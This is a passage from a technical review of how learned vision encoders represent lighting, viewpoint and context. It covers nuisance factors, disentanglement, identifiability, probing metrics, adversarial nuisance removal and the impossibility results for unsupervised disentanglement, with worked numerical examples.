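# Can the variables inside a learned vision system be recovered, tested and trusted when lighting, viewpoint and context affect them?

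## What is a learned perception module, and what is a nuisance factor?

A perception module is the part of a machine that turns sensor data into variables that the rest of the machine uses. In a typical driver-assistance system, a camera delivers millions of pixel values, the module turns them into a few numbers, such as the distance to the car ahead, and the braking controller uses those numbers. A learned perception module gets its method for turning pixels into numbers from training rather than from hand-written rules. Engineers choose a neural network and an objective, and training on many images sets the network's parameters.

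The core of such a module is an encoder, a function that maps an image to a list of numbers. The list is the image's representation, and each number in it is a code. Few codes have a predefined meaning, and most of them change when the sun moves, the camera tilts or the background changes. Researchers therefore want to know whether the properties of the scene can be recovered from these codes, how to test this, and when a machine can safely act on the recovered properties.

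The usual way to pose the problem begins with how an image comes about. Call the image x. Its pixel values depend on factors, which are properties of the scene or the camera: where an object stands, what colour the lamp is, how high the lens sits. The factors that a task needs are its signal factors, s. The factors that change the image but are of no interest to the task are its nuisance factors, n. Then

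x = g(s, n),

where the mixing function g covers everything between the scene and the image file, from the way light falls on surfaces to the response of the sensor. The encoder f runs in the other direction and produces the representation z = f(x). Its only input is x. It never receives s or n.

This split assumes little. In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) prove that for any task with a discrete answer y, there is some variable n, statistically independent of y, such that the image is a deterministic function of y and n. The proof shows only that such an n exists, and n need not be lighting or any other factor a person could name.

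### One pixel, two explanations

A matte patch that reflects 0.8 of the light falling on it sends 40 units to the camera under an illumination of 50 units. A darker patch that reflects 0.4 also sends 40 units under an illumination of 100. Any other combination of reflectance and illumination whose product is 40 fits the pixel equally well. Since a surface cannot reflect more light than it receives, the pixel value implies only that the illumination is at least 40.

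*Relighting from a Single Image* (2024) uses a standard model in which every pixel is the product of reflectance, which belongs to the surface, and shading, which is the only part that the light affects. *Invariant Descriptors for Intrinsic Reflectance Optimization* (2022) calls recovering both factors from a pixel ill-posed and under-constrained, because there are two unknowns and only one known value.

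A whole image has more pixels but also more unknowns. Barron and Malik (2020) point out in *Shape, Illumination, and Reflectance from Shading* that infinitely many combinations of shape, paint and light reproduce a single image exactly. An image that seems to show a bent sheet with a dark stroke of paint could instead show a realistic painting on a flat canvas, or a pattern projected by several lamps.

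Surroundings can narrow the choice. Suppose a neighbouring patch sends 20 units, compared with the first patch's 40, and the same light falls on both. Then the first patch reflects twice as much as the second, however bright the lamp. This gives only the ratio of the two reflectances, which could be 0.8 and 0.4 or 0.4 and 0.2. If the picture also contains a sheet of paper known to reflect 0.9, and it sends 45 units, the illumination must be 50 and the first patch must reflect 0.8. This assumes that the same light falls on all three surfaces, so the inference fails if a shadow covers only some of them. Once recognised, though, a shadow is useful because it shows how one surface looks under two levels of light.

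A second view helps by revealing the surface's shape. It doesn't add a new brightness value, because a matte surface looks equally bright from every direction, so a second camera aimed at the patch would also record 40. Once the shape is roughly known, it is easier to work out how much of the brightness comes from shading, which depends on the tilt of the surface towards the light. *Variational Reflectance Estimation from Multi-view Images* (2017) uses multiple views for this purpose.

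When such clues run out, a vision system has to choose among the remaining explanations. Barron and Malik's method searches for the most probable combination of shape, reflectance and light that reproduces the image. It assumes that most surfaces curve gently, that large areas share one colour of paint, and that the light resembles the light in everyday scenes. Given a skilful painting of a bent sheet, such a method would probably report a real bent sheet. A learned encoder also depends on assumptions, but they come from training and nobody has written them down.

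### The task decides what counts as a nuisance

*Visual Representations* (Soatto and Chiuso, 2014) describes a visual task as a question about the scene, such as which object is present or which way to move next. Viewpoint, partial occlusion and illumination are nuisances only relative to that question.

The direction of the light is a severe nuisance factor in face recognition. Adini, Moses and Ullman (1997), in *Face Recognition*, used photographs of 25 men from a tightly controlled database, with each face lit once from the left and once from the right. They counted a face as missed if its two photographs differed more from each other than one of them differed from another man's photograph under the same light. When they compared raw pixel values, they missed all 25 faces and confused each with every other, so changing the light altered the image more than changing the man did. They also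 tried 107 processed versions of the images, including edge maps and filters modelled on cells in the visual cortex. Most of these missed over half the faces, and the best still missed 20 percent. All the filters were designed by hand, so the results show how severe the nuisance is but are little evidence of how a modern learned encoder would cope.

An encoder that ignored light direction would be ideal for recognising faces but useless for relighting a photograph, where the user wants to set the light direction, for instance to make a room lit from the window appear lit from the door. *PI-Light* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a relighting system that takes a photograph and a target lighting, given as a shaded grey ball. Its first stage estimates the base colour, orientation, roughness and metallic quality of the surfaces. Its second stage produces the image under the new light,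 using a slightly richer version of the product above that adds mirror-like highlights to base colour times diffuse shading. The training data include more than 10,000 objects, each rendered from 10 viewpoints under 10 lightings. In the paper's comparison, an earlier method that separates surface and light less cleanly changed the colour of a carpet in one picture, and in another put the light at the left rear when the request was for light from the left.

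Achille and Soatto formally define a nuisance as a factor that affects the image but carries no information about the answer. This is narrower than the everyday sense, which is a factor of no interest to the task. If boats always float on water in a collection of photographs, the water helps to predict the label "boat", so it does not meet the formal definition within that collection. Most engineers would still call the water a nuisance, since they want a detector that also finds a boat on a trailer. The everyday sense is more useful for systems that operate outside their training conditions.

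### Discarding a factor or keeping it apart

There are two quite different ways to deal with a nuisance. A representation is invariant to a factor if it does not change when that factor changes. It is disentangled if each code depends on one factor, and entangled if a code depends on several. Suppose an encoder has enough context to work out both the reflectance of the patch and the light on it, and someone then doubles the light:

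| Codes in the representation | Light at 50 | Light at 100 | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| reflectance | 0.8 | 0.8 | invariant to light |
| reflectance; light | 0.8; 50 | 0.8; 100 | disentangled |
| reflectance × light; reflectance ÷ light | 40; 0.016 | 80; 0.008 | entangled |

The entangled pair loses no information. Multiplying its two codes and taking the square root recovers 0.8 in both columns. But a controller that reads either code alone will respond to the lamp as well as the surface. The invariant representation is safe to read but does not record the light. Ignoring the light code in the disentangled pair gives the invariant representation, but the light cannot then be recovered.

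Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in the influential review *Representation Learning*, name "the preservation of information" as the central difference between the two goals. They prefer to keep factors and separate them, because it is often hard to determine in advance which variations will matter, and because one set of features may have to serve several tasks, each with its own relevant subset. They conclude that the most robust approach is to disentangle as many factors as possible and discard as little information as is practical.

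There is also an argument for discarding information about nuisances. If a representation retains it, a classifier built on that representation can fit accidental links between nuisances and labels in the training data. To prevent this, Achille and Soatto prove that a representation with all the information needed for the task is as insensitive to nuisances as possible exactly when it holds as little other information about the image as possible. Soatto and Chiuso add that the loss of information may be harmless. Averaging an image over all rotations about its centre produces concentric circles, which aren't enough to rebuild the original but may still be enough to tell one class of image from another.

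Much depends on how settled the task is. For one fixed classifier, discarding is reasonable. A perception module usually feeds several components, and some of them may not exist yet when the module goes into training, which makes Bengio and colleagues' argument the stronger one there. (The vocabulary is a trap in this literature. Achille and Soatto call a representation disentangled when its codes are statistically independent of each other, which is a different property from having one factor per code.)

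Large networks sometimes separate a factor without being trained to do so. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) examines eight pretrained vision models on rendered scenes in which the camera moves while the centres of two objects stay at fixed pixels. In all eight, the viewing direction lies in a single plane within the space of codes, and the plane keeps its orientation when lighting, colours, floors and object shapes change. This is weaker than strict disentanglement, because a plane can cut across many codes at once. Even so, simple methods can read the viewing direction from the same plane when the lighting changes.

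### What recovery means, and how to score it

A factor is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, up to a stated class of harmless transformations. The reflectance of the lone patch is not identifiable from its pixel alone, but it becomes identifiable when the sheet of paper is also in view.

The harmless transformations must be specified because no encoder can be expected to return factors in the units and order a person would choose. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives this condition: when an image is formed from the factors and then encoded, the result must equal h(factors), where h belongs to a class named beforehand. The strictest class the paper considers allows only reordering and rescaling, such as listing light before surface or expressing reflectance in percent. A wider class lets each factor be transformed by its own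 nonlinear function. Another allows any invertible linear mixture, so each encoded variable may combine all the factors. A claim that a method "identifies the factors" therefore means little unless the class is specified, and even the weaker versions require assumptions beyond the images themselves.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that earlier work often treated as one. Statistical identifiability means that separate training runs reach the same representation, up to a simple transformation. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches the factors that generated the data, again up to a simple transformation. If every run of some method returned the raw brightness of the patch, 40, the runs would agree perfectly, but their output would still mix the effects of surface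 and light.

Even agreement between training runs depends on which transformations the comparison allows. Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of ResNet-18, a common image network. The average mismatch was 0.382 of the diameter of the representation space when they could only pair the two copies' codes one to one, and 0.175 when they could apply any linear map. The two networks held similar information but spread it differently over their codes.

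To find out whether a representation contains a factor, researchers train a small model, called a probe, to predict the factor from the codes. They train it on images for which they know the factor's true value. R² is the share of the factor's variance that the probe predicts. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the usual method, which is to fit a linear regression, divide the sum of its squared errors by the total squared deviation of the factor from its mean, and subtract the result from 1. If the light in four images is 50, 100, 150 and 200, and the probe predicts 60, 90, 160 and 190, the squared errors add up to 400 and the squared deviations to 12,500, so R² is about 0.97. A probe that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0.

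The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, is a stricter measure. To calculate it, we first find the correlation between every factor and every code, ignoring the sign because it makes no difference whether a position code runs from left to right or from right to left. An algorithm then finds the one-to-one matching of factors to codes with the highest total correlation, and the MCC is the average correlation over the matched pairs. For example, suppose reflectance correlates at 0.1 with the first code and 0.9 with the second, while light correlates at 0.8 with the first and 0.3 with the second. The best matching pairs reflectance with the second code and light with the first, so the MCC is the average of 0.9 and 0.8, which is 0.85.

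The two scores, linear-probe R² and MCC, can differ for the same encoder. If two independent factors have equal variance, and one code is their sum and the other their difference, a linear probe recovers both factors perfectly, so R² is 1. But each code has a correlation of only about 0.71 with each factor, so the MCC is about 0.71. Linear-probe R² measures recovery up to a linear mixture, while MCC measures how well each factor matches a single code. Joshi and colleagues show that common scores, including these two, can mislead when their hidden assumptions fail. Both scores also require the true values of the factors, which are easy to get for rendered scenes but mostly missing for ordinary photographs.

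### Three questions for anyone who relies on the codes

A sorting machine might keep pale tiles and reject dark ones. Its camera measures the light coming off each tile, its perception module estimates the illumination, and the machine divides the measured light by the estimated illumination to get the tile's reflectance.

Whether the tile's factors can be recovered depends on what the module has besides single images, such as paired views, labels, or images taken after someone deliberately dims the lamp.

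A probe can test whether information about the light is recoverable from the codes, but a good score does not show that the rest of the network uses that information. *Beyond the Training Cameras* reports that in the image generator PixArt-α, the plane that encodes viewing direction passes that information on to later layers, yet editing the plane changes the objects in the picture and not the viewpoint.

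The sorting machine can wrongly reject a pale tile if it uses the probe from the example above, even though the probe's R² is 0.97. A tile with a reflectance of 0.8 under an illumination of 50 sends 40 units of light to the camera. If the probe estimates the illumination as 60, the machine computes a reflectance of 40/60, or about 0.67, and rejects the tile if the cut-off is 0.7.

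## Why does training mix lighting and context into a network's variables?

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a loss, and a classifier's loss usually measures only how well the network predicts labels. It does not measure whether each code depends on a single factor. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple argument for layers that do not apply a non-linear function to each code. If an invertible linear map mixes the codes of such a layer and the next layer's weights undo the map, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. A network with one code for reflectance and another for light therefore has the same loss as one whose two codes each mix both.

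This explains why codes blend factors, but it doesn't explain why they include lighting at all, since a network that only has to name objects could discard it. Achille and Soatto offer a theory of when training removes a nuisance like lighting, which changes the image but not the object's name.

### Less information leaves less room for nuisances

The theory measures dependence by mutual information, I(a; b), which is the amount by which knowing b reduces uncertainty about a. It is zero when a and b are independent. I(z; n) measures how much the codes z depend on the nuisance n. A representation z is sufficient if it holds as much information about the label y as the image x does, or I(z; y) = I(x; y). It is minimal if no other sufficient representation holds less information about the image.

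Since a nuisance in Achille and Soatto's formal sense is independent of the label, information about one does not double as information about the other, and both have to fit within I(z; x), the total that the codes hold about the image. A sufficient representation already spends I(x; y) of that total on the label. This leaves a limit for any nuisance:

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y).

For legible images of ten equally common digits, naming the digit takes about 3.3 bits. A code that identifies the digit and holds 10 bits about the image can therefore hold at most 6.7 bits about any nuisance, and one that holds 4 bits can hold at most 0.7. The proof also shows that the information held about some nuisance always comes close to this limit, although that nuisance need not be lighting.

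Ordinary training does not directly penalise I(z; x), the information that the representation z carries about the input x, but a network's design can reduce it. A layer that is narrow or adds random noise passes on less information, and in a simple chain of layers the later ones cannot recover what was lost. If the last layer is still sufficient, meaning it keeps all the input's information about the task, it is at least as insensitive to nuisances as the layers before it.

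The more surprising part of the theory concerns the weights. The information in the weights is the amount that the trained parameters reveal about the training set. It is large for a network that has memorised its images and zero for one whose weights are pure noise. In Achille and Soatto's model, random noise of strength α multiplies every weight, and more noise means less stored information. For a single linear layer with uncorrelated inputs, they prove that

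g(α) ≤ [I(z; x) + TC(z)] / (number of codes) ≤ g(α) + c, where g(α) = −½ log(1 − e^(−α)).

TC(z), the total correlation, measures how far the codes are from being statistically independent. The term c is small when the input has many dimensions. Raising α from 0.1 to 1 lowers g from about 1.18 to 0.23 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Noisier weights therefore make the codes hold less information about the image, which tightens the limit on nuisances.

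The argument is weaker for a real network than for a single layer. The result for many layers is only an upper limit, which may be loose, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, which violates the assumption. Achille and Soatto also argue that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, limits the information in the weights even without an explicit penalty. It tends to settle where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, so the weights need not be precise. This is a reason to expect training to reduce the influence of nuisances somewhat, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will ignore any particular one.

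Their test used handwritten digits with ten small squares pasted at random over each. They trained the same classifier several times, with a different penalty on the information in the weights each time. To estimate I(z; n), the information the codes carry about the squares, they trained a separate network to judge whether a set of codes came from an image with a given pattern of squares. As the information in the weights fell, this estimate fell too, while the information about the digit held steady. The estimate isn't guaranteed to be accurate, and a poor judging network could miss a real dependence. The squares were also placed independently of the digit, whereas real backgrounds are often correlated with the object in front of them.

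### When the nuisance predicts the label

Suppose half the photographs in a collection show boats, and water appears in 90 percent of the boat pictures and 10 percent of the others. Knowing whether a picture contains water then provides about 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to say "boat" or "not boat". The limit above no longer applies, because the nuisance (water) and the label (boat or not) are not independent. Even a representation that recorded only the label would share those 0.53 bits with the presence of water, so no representation that fully determines the label can be invariant to water.

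This leftover dependence is harmless if the network recognises boats by their hulls. But water is often easier to detect than a small or half-hidden hull, and using it as evidence lowers the loss. Penalising the amount of information the network keeps is unlikely to prevent this, because recording whether there is water takes at most one bit.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how far image classifiers of the time relied on backgrounds. They sorted part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad classes such as dog, vehicle and fish, with 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. They then separated the objects from their backgrounds and recombined them.

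Networks trained on pictures with the object removed still named its class correctly about 40 to 50 percent of the time, against 11 percent for guessing, so the backgrounds held usable information. To test whether normally trained networks used it, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto a background from another image, either of the same class or of a randomly chosen class. Pasting leaves visible traces either way, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the background's class. ResNet-50, trained on a larger set of photographs from the nine classes, scored 89.9 percent with matching backgrounds and 75.6 percent with random ones. The gap was 13 to 22 points across the networks trained on that set, and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on the whole of ImageNet. A preliminary check found no sign that ImageNet's finer classes or greater number of images explained the smaller gap.

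They also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5 percent of the objects, at least one background led the classifier to output the background's class. This figure comes from a deliberate attack, so the gap with random backgrounds is a better guide to ordinary use.

Training on random backgrounds, a form of data augmentation, removed most of the dependence. Accuracy rose by 17.3 points on test images with random backgrounds and fell to 15 percent on backgrounds alone. This is good evidence that the correlation in the training data was the main cause. The network also became less accurate on the original photographs, where the background helps. The more accurate networks in the study generally relied on backgrounds less, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for current models. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) still uses the same basic control, testing recognition on cut-out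 objects against plain or noise backgrounds.

### More factors than units

A network may also mix factors because it has too few units to give each factor its own unit. Elhage and colleagues use the term "superposition" for when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that corresponds to a direction in the space of codes.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two features encoded in one number. Suppose the features are snow and water, and each appears independently in 5 percent of images. The code is +1 for snow alone, −1 for water alone and 0 for neither. When both are present they cancel and the code is wrongly 0, but this happens in only 0.25 percent of images. A decoder that reads positive values as snow and negative values as water recovers each feature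 with an R² of about 0.95. The best linear probe gets only 0.5, however rare the features are. A feature can therefore be almost fully recoverable even when its linear probe score is mediocre.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five in a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up some of its neighbours. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how this interference grows as a network packs features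 more tightly. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

If superposition does carry over from the small networks, it probably explains the mixing of context better than the mixing of lighting. Superposition helps when features are usually absent, as snow, water and shop signs are. Light comes from some direction in nearly every photograph, and in the small networks a feature that was almost always present either got its own dimension or was not represented. The free choice of axes described at the start of this section seems a likelier reason for blended lighting codes.

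Shi and colleagues note that a rotation alone, like the earlier pair of codes that held a sum and a difference, is easy to undo without losing information. Superposition is harder to undo because the features overlap whichever axes are used. Recovering them may take a non-linear decoder, and even that fails when too many features are present at once.

### Removing a nuisance on purpose

If the training images come with labels for the nuisance, researchers can penalise dependence on it:

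loss = error on the task + λ × (dependence of z on n).

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. One way to measure the dependence is to compare the distribution of codes across lighting conditions. *Learning unbiased features* (2014) does this with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, which shrinks as the distributions become more similar. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015) uses the same statistic in a model that also learns to reconstruct the image.

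Adversarial training uses another network, called a discriminator, to measure how much information about a nuisance such as lighting remains in the codes. In *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (2017), the discriminator learns to predict the nuisance from the codes while a predictor learns the main task from the same codes. Training adjusts the encoder to make the predictor more accurate and the discriminator less accurate. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019) instead trains the encoder to make the discriminator as uncertain as possible.

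All four methods used the same photographs, the Extended Yale B images of 38 people under many light directions, sorted into five lighting groups. Training used one image of each person from each group, 190 in all, and testing used the rest. The task was to identify the person, and a probe then predicted the lighting group from the codes. Guessing among five equally common groups would be right 20 percent of the time.

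*Unified Adversarial Invariance* (Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that needs no lighting labels. An encoder produces two sets of codes. A predictor identifies the person from the first set, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the second set plus a noisy copy of the first. Because the noisy copy is unreliable, information that helps rebuild the image but doesn't help identify the person tends to move into the second set. Two adversarial networks are trained to predict each set from the other, which discourages overlap between them.

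| Method | Lighting labels in training | Person named correctly | Lighting group predicted from codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on raw pixels | no | 78% | 96% |
| *Learning unbiased features* | yes | 82% | not reported |
| *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* | yes | 85% | 57% |
| *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* | yes | 89% | 57% |
| *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* | yes | 89% | 40% |
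| Jaiswal and colleagues, plain classifier | no | 90% | 60% |
| Jaiswal and colleagues, two sets of codes | no | 95% | 24% |

Removing lighting did not make it harder to identify people, because the training set showed every person under every kind of light, so lighting gave no clue to identity. The plain classifier, trained without a penalty, did about as well on both measures as the 2017 adversarial method. The studies did not all use the same probe, so differences of a few points mean little, but the comparison does not show much benefit from adversarial removal.

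The version with two sets of codes did much better. A probe could still read the lighting group from the second set with 89 percent accuracy, so the system had moved the lighting information rather than destroyed it. Without its adversaries, the same system scored 94 percent on people and 28 percent on lighting, so most of the improvement came from the competition between naming the person and rebuilding the image.

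Jaiswal and colleagues also tested their method on rendered images of 1,393 chairs, with the chair's orientation as the nuisance. A probe predicted the orientation group with 70 percent accuracy from the codes of a plain classifier, 69 percent from those of the 2017 adversarial method, and 34 percent from those of their own method. The adversarial method barely lowered the probe's accuracy in this test, but more careful tuning might have helped it, and Jaiswal and colleagues were comparing it with their own method on a data set they chose.

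Extended Yale B is also an easy test. *Learning unbiased features* notes that a standard physical model of matte surfaces describes its lighting very well. The dataset has lighting labels because the photographers controlled the lamp. A car's camera will record glare, wet roads and broken shadows that nobody has labelled. The method without lighting labels avoids this problem only when the nuisance is independent of the task. It sorts factors by whether they help to predict the task label, so it would keep the water around a boat as well as the hull.

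### When the adversary finds nothing

If a probe fails to predict the lighting from the codes, the codes may still contain that information in a form the probe cannot detect. Suppose two codes have the same sign when the light comes from the left and opposite signs when it comes from the right, with all four combinations of signs equally common. Neither code alone helps predict the direction, and a linear classifier cannot reliably separate the two cases, but the sign of the codes' product always identifies the direction.

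The Yale B faces provide a milder example. In *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, Lopez, Regier and colleagues (2018) penalised a general measure of statistical dependence between codes and light direction. Afterwards, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, identified the lighting group with 48 percent accuracy. Logistic regression, a much simpler probe, reached 71 percent, so testing with the forest alone would have made the removal look far more successful.

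An adversary's failure during training is especially weak evidence that information has been removed, because the encoder has adapted to that particular adversary. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) reports that the adversary's accuracy ended near 50 percent, which is chance, while a separate classifier trained afterwards did substantially better. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also finds that the adversary's success declined during training, yet logistic regression could still recover a considerable amount of the information that training should have removed. The paper attributes this to adversaries with limited capacity and to nuisances that are correlated with the target.

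Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, drop the adversary and minimise a single information measure directly. They call adversarial training unnecessary and sometimes counter-productive. In Jaiswal and colleagues' comparison on Yale B, lighting could still be predicted with 45 percent accuracy after using this method, and people were identified correctly 82 percent of the time. The method therefore removed more information about lighting than the 2017 adversary, but also lost some information about identity.

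Other methods erase a property from the codes after training. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that even when a linear classifier cannot recover the property from the codes, a classifier that combines several linear scores can still sometimes do so. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, find that existing methods are still vulnerable to non-linear attacks. Stronger erasure removes useful information, though they report a smaller loss when the original representation is better disentangled.

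Tests have become stricter. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests its erased codes with three more kinds of probe. On a set of written biographies, none predicts gender more than 3.1 points better than always guessing the more common answer. On another text collection, one probe still scores about 7 points above that baseline. This is much better evidence than the failure of a single adversary, but it covers only text and the kinds of probe that were tried.

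When a nuisance such as the background is correlated with the label, a probe can guess it from the class alone. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) therefore trains a separate probe within each class, where the class gives no clue. In its tests, the method consistently leaks less information about the nuisance than the erasure methods it builds on. The test data include Waterbirds, a set of bird images with land or water backgrounds.

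Even removing the named factor completely may not be enough. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (2024) warns that combinations of other attributes can stand in for one that training has removed. For example, a boat detector that no longer registers water could still rely on jetties, ropes and gulls. The study also finds that, among methods that intervene during training, adversarial removal had the lowest accuracy on every data set.

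## Can the underlying factors be recovered from images alone?

Most images come without labels for the lighting or the task. In general, no method can recover the factors from such images alone, because many different sets of factors could have produced the same collection. Recovery is possible only with assumptions about how the factors combine into an image, and the simplest assumption is that they are added together.

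### When the factors add up

Suppose two people talk in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the weights are unknown. Linear independent component analysis (linear ICA) can recover the voices from the recordings. Its model is x = As, where x holds the recordings, s the sources (here, the voices) and the matrix A the weights. It assumes that the sources are statistically independent, that at most one of them is normally distributed (Gaussian), and that there are at least as many recordings as sources.

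The first step is whitening, which transforms the recordings so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The whitened recordings then differ from the sources only by a rotation. The second step is to find the rotation whose outputs are least like normal variables, since a sum of independent variables is usually closer to normal than the variables themselves. One measure of the difference from normal is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal variable and −1.2 for a variable spread evenly over a range. An equal mixture of two evenly spread sources has an excess kurtosis of −0.6, so a rotation that brings both outputs back to −1.2 recovers the sources.

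Nelson and colleagues trace the guarantee to a theorem that Pierre Comon published in 1994. The theorem does not determine the order or scale of the sources, because the recordings do not show which voice comes first or whether a quiet voice was close to a sensitive microphone. The method fails if two sources are normally distributed, because every rotation of them has an excess kurtosis of 0, so kurtosis cannot identify the correct one.

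The brightness of a matte pixel is reflectance times illumination, so the two factors add on a log scale. Position does not add this way, because averaging a picture of a ball on the left with one of the same ball on the right gives two faint balls, not one ball in the middle. Images therefore call for nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), which doesn't require the factors to combine linearly.

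### When the mixing function can be anything

Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the sources of a nonlinear mixture are not identifiable without further assumptions. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a version of this result for disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

Let a be the logarithm of reflectance and b the logarithm of illumination, shifted and scaled so that both are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1). Suppose also that every image shows enough of the surroundings to determine both values exactly. The difficulty here is not missing information, as it was with the lone pixel. Now define

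a′ = (a + b)/√2 and b′ = (a − b)/√2.

Each has a mean of 0 and a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which for jointly normal variables means that they are independent. So a′ and b′ are independent standard normals too. If the true mixing function g makes each image from a and b, then

g′(a′, b′) = g((a′ + b′)/√2, (a′ − b′)/√2)

makes the same image from a′ and b′. Both descriptions produce the same images equally often, so a method that receives only images has no evidence for one over the other. Yet they behave very differently. Raising b from 0 to 1 makes the lamp brighter and leaves a alone, but it raises a′ by 0.71 and lowers b′ by 0.71. Apart from units, a′ and b′ are the logarithms of reflectance times light and reflectance divided by light, the entangled pair of codes from the first section.

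Rotation works here because a cloud of normally distributed points looks the same from every angle. For other distributions, Locatello and colleagues first convert each factor to its percentile, then to the standard normal value at that percentile. They rotate these values and undo the two conversions.

Suppose reflectance is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and illumination evenly between 0 and 200. A reflectance of 0.8 is at the 80th percentile, where the standard normal value is 0.84. An illumination of 50 is at the 25th percentile, where the value is −0.67. The sum and difference of these two normal values, divided by √2, are 0.12 and 1.07. Those are at the 55th and 86th percentiles of the standard normal, which convert back to a "reflectance" of 0.55 and an "illumination" of 172.

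| | Light at 50 | Light at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| True reflectance; light | 0.8; 50 | 0.8; 100 |
| Rival codes | 0.55; 172 | 0.72; 145 |

The rival codes are independent and evenly spread over the same ranges as the true factors, but both change when only the lamp changes. The theorem shows that whenever there are two or more independent factors with continuous distributions, there are infinitely many such sets of rival codes in which every code depends on every factor. The proof covers only independent factors, but Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

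Anyone who knew that a pixel's value is reflectance times light could reject the rivals in the table, since 0.55 × 172 is about 94 and the pixel's value is 40. But the theorem assumes no such knowledge, and a sufficiently flexible neural network can learn to turn 0.55 and 172 into 40. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement from images alone needs inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) that suit the data. A preference for multiplying the factors would give the right answer here only because the light leaving a matte surface is its reflectance times the light reaching it.

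### What a result may leave undetermined

The table compares the three classes of harmless transformation from the first section. In it, s is the list of true factors, z is the list of codes, r is reflectance and l is light.

| Class | Form | Possible codes | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | z = PDs, where P reorders and D rescales | 2l; −r | name each code and set its units |
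| Elementwise nonlinear | each code is an invertible function of one factor | log l; r³ | fit a calibration curve for each code |
| Affine | z = As + c, where A is an invertible matrix | r + l; r − l + 3 | fit a linear map |

The elementwise and affine classes overlap, but neither contains the other. The function log l is elementwise but not affine. The sum r + l is affine, but it is not elementwise because it depends on two factors. The evenly spread rivals from the theorem lie outside all three classes because they combine the factors nonlinearly.

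If the factors are recovered up to an affine map, the remaining ambiguity is fairly mild. When ten codes are an exact affine mixture of ten factors, eleven suitably varied images with known factors are enough to determine the map. Linear ICA can reduce the ambiguity to permutation and rescaling without any labels, provided the factors are independent and at most one is normally distributed.

### Twelve thousand trained models

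The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but a method's built-in biases might still suit ordinary pictures. Locatello and colleagues tested six leading methods of the time, all based on the variational autoencoder. In this model, an encoder gives a mean and a spread for each code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from codes drawn at random around those means. Training also penalises code distributions that differ from independent standard normals. Some of the six methods strengthen this penalty or relax it gradually, and others add a penalty on dependence between codes. By itself, a penalty on dependence cannot distinguish a and b from a′ and b′, because both pairs are independent.

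Each method ran with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 models across all methods. All the models used the same network design and ten codes. The images were toy-like, and their factors were known. One data set consisted of simple shapes pasted onto patches of Munch's *The Scream*.

The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random seed. Differences in the seed often allowed a run with a poor setting to beat a run with a good one.

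This would matter less if there were a way to identify the runs that happened to score well. Measures that need no labels, such as the error in rebuilding the image, did not reliably predict the scores. Locatello and colleagues also tried using labels to choose the method's settings on one data set, then reusing those settings elsewhere. With the same data set and score, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one 80.7 percent of the time. This fell to 59.3 percent on a randomly chosen data set, and to 54.9 percent, not much better than chance, when the score was also chosen at random.

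The penalties made the randomly drawn codes less correlated. But people normally use the means as the representation, and for most methods the means became more dependent on each other as the penalty grew. Classifiers trained on representations with higher disentanglement scores also did not consistently need fewer labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues urge caution about this last finding, because their models rarely disentangled the factors reliably. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the scores do not always measure the same notion of disentanglement.

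Some runs scored well, so these methods can reach good solutions, but they provide no way to identify one without labels. The study used one network design and small, simple images, so its percentages describe that generation of methods and are not estimates for today's large networks.

### Runs that agree with each other

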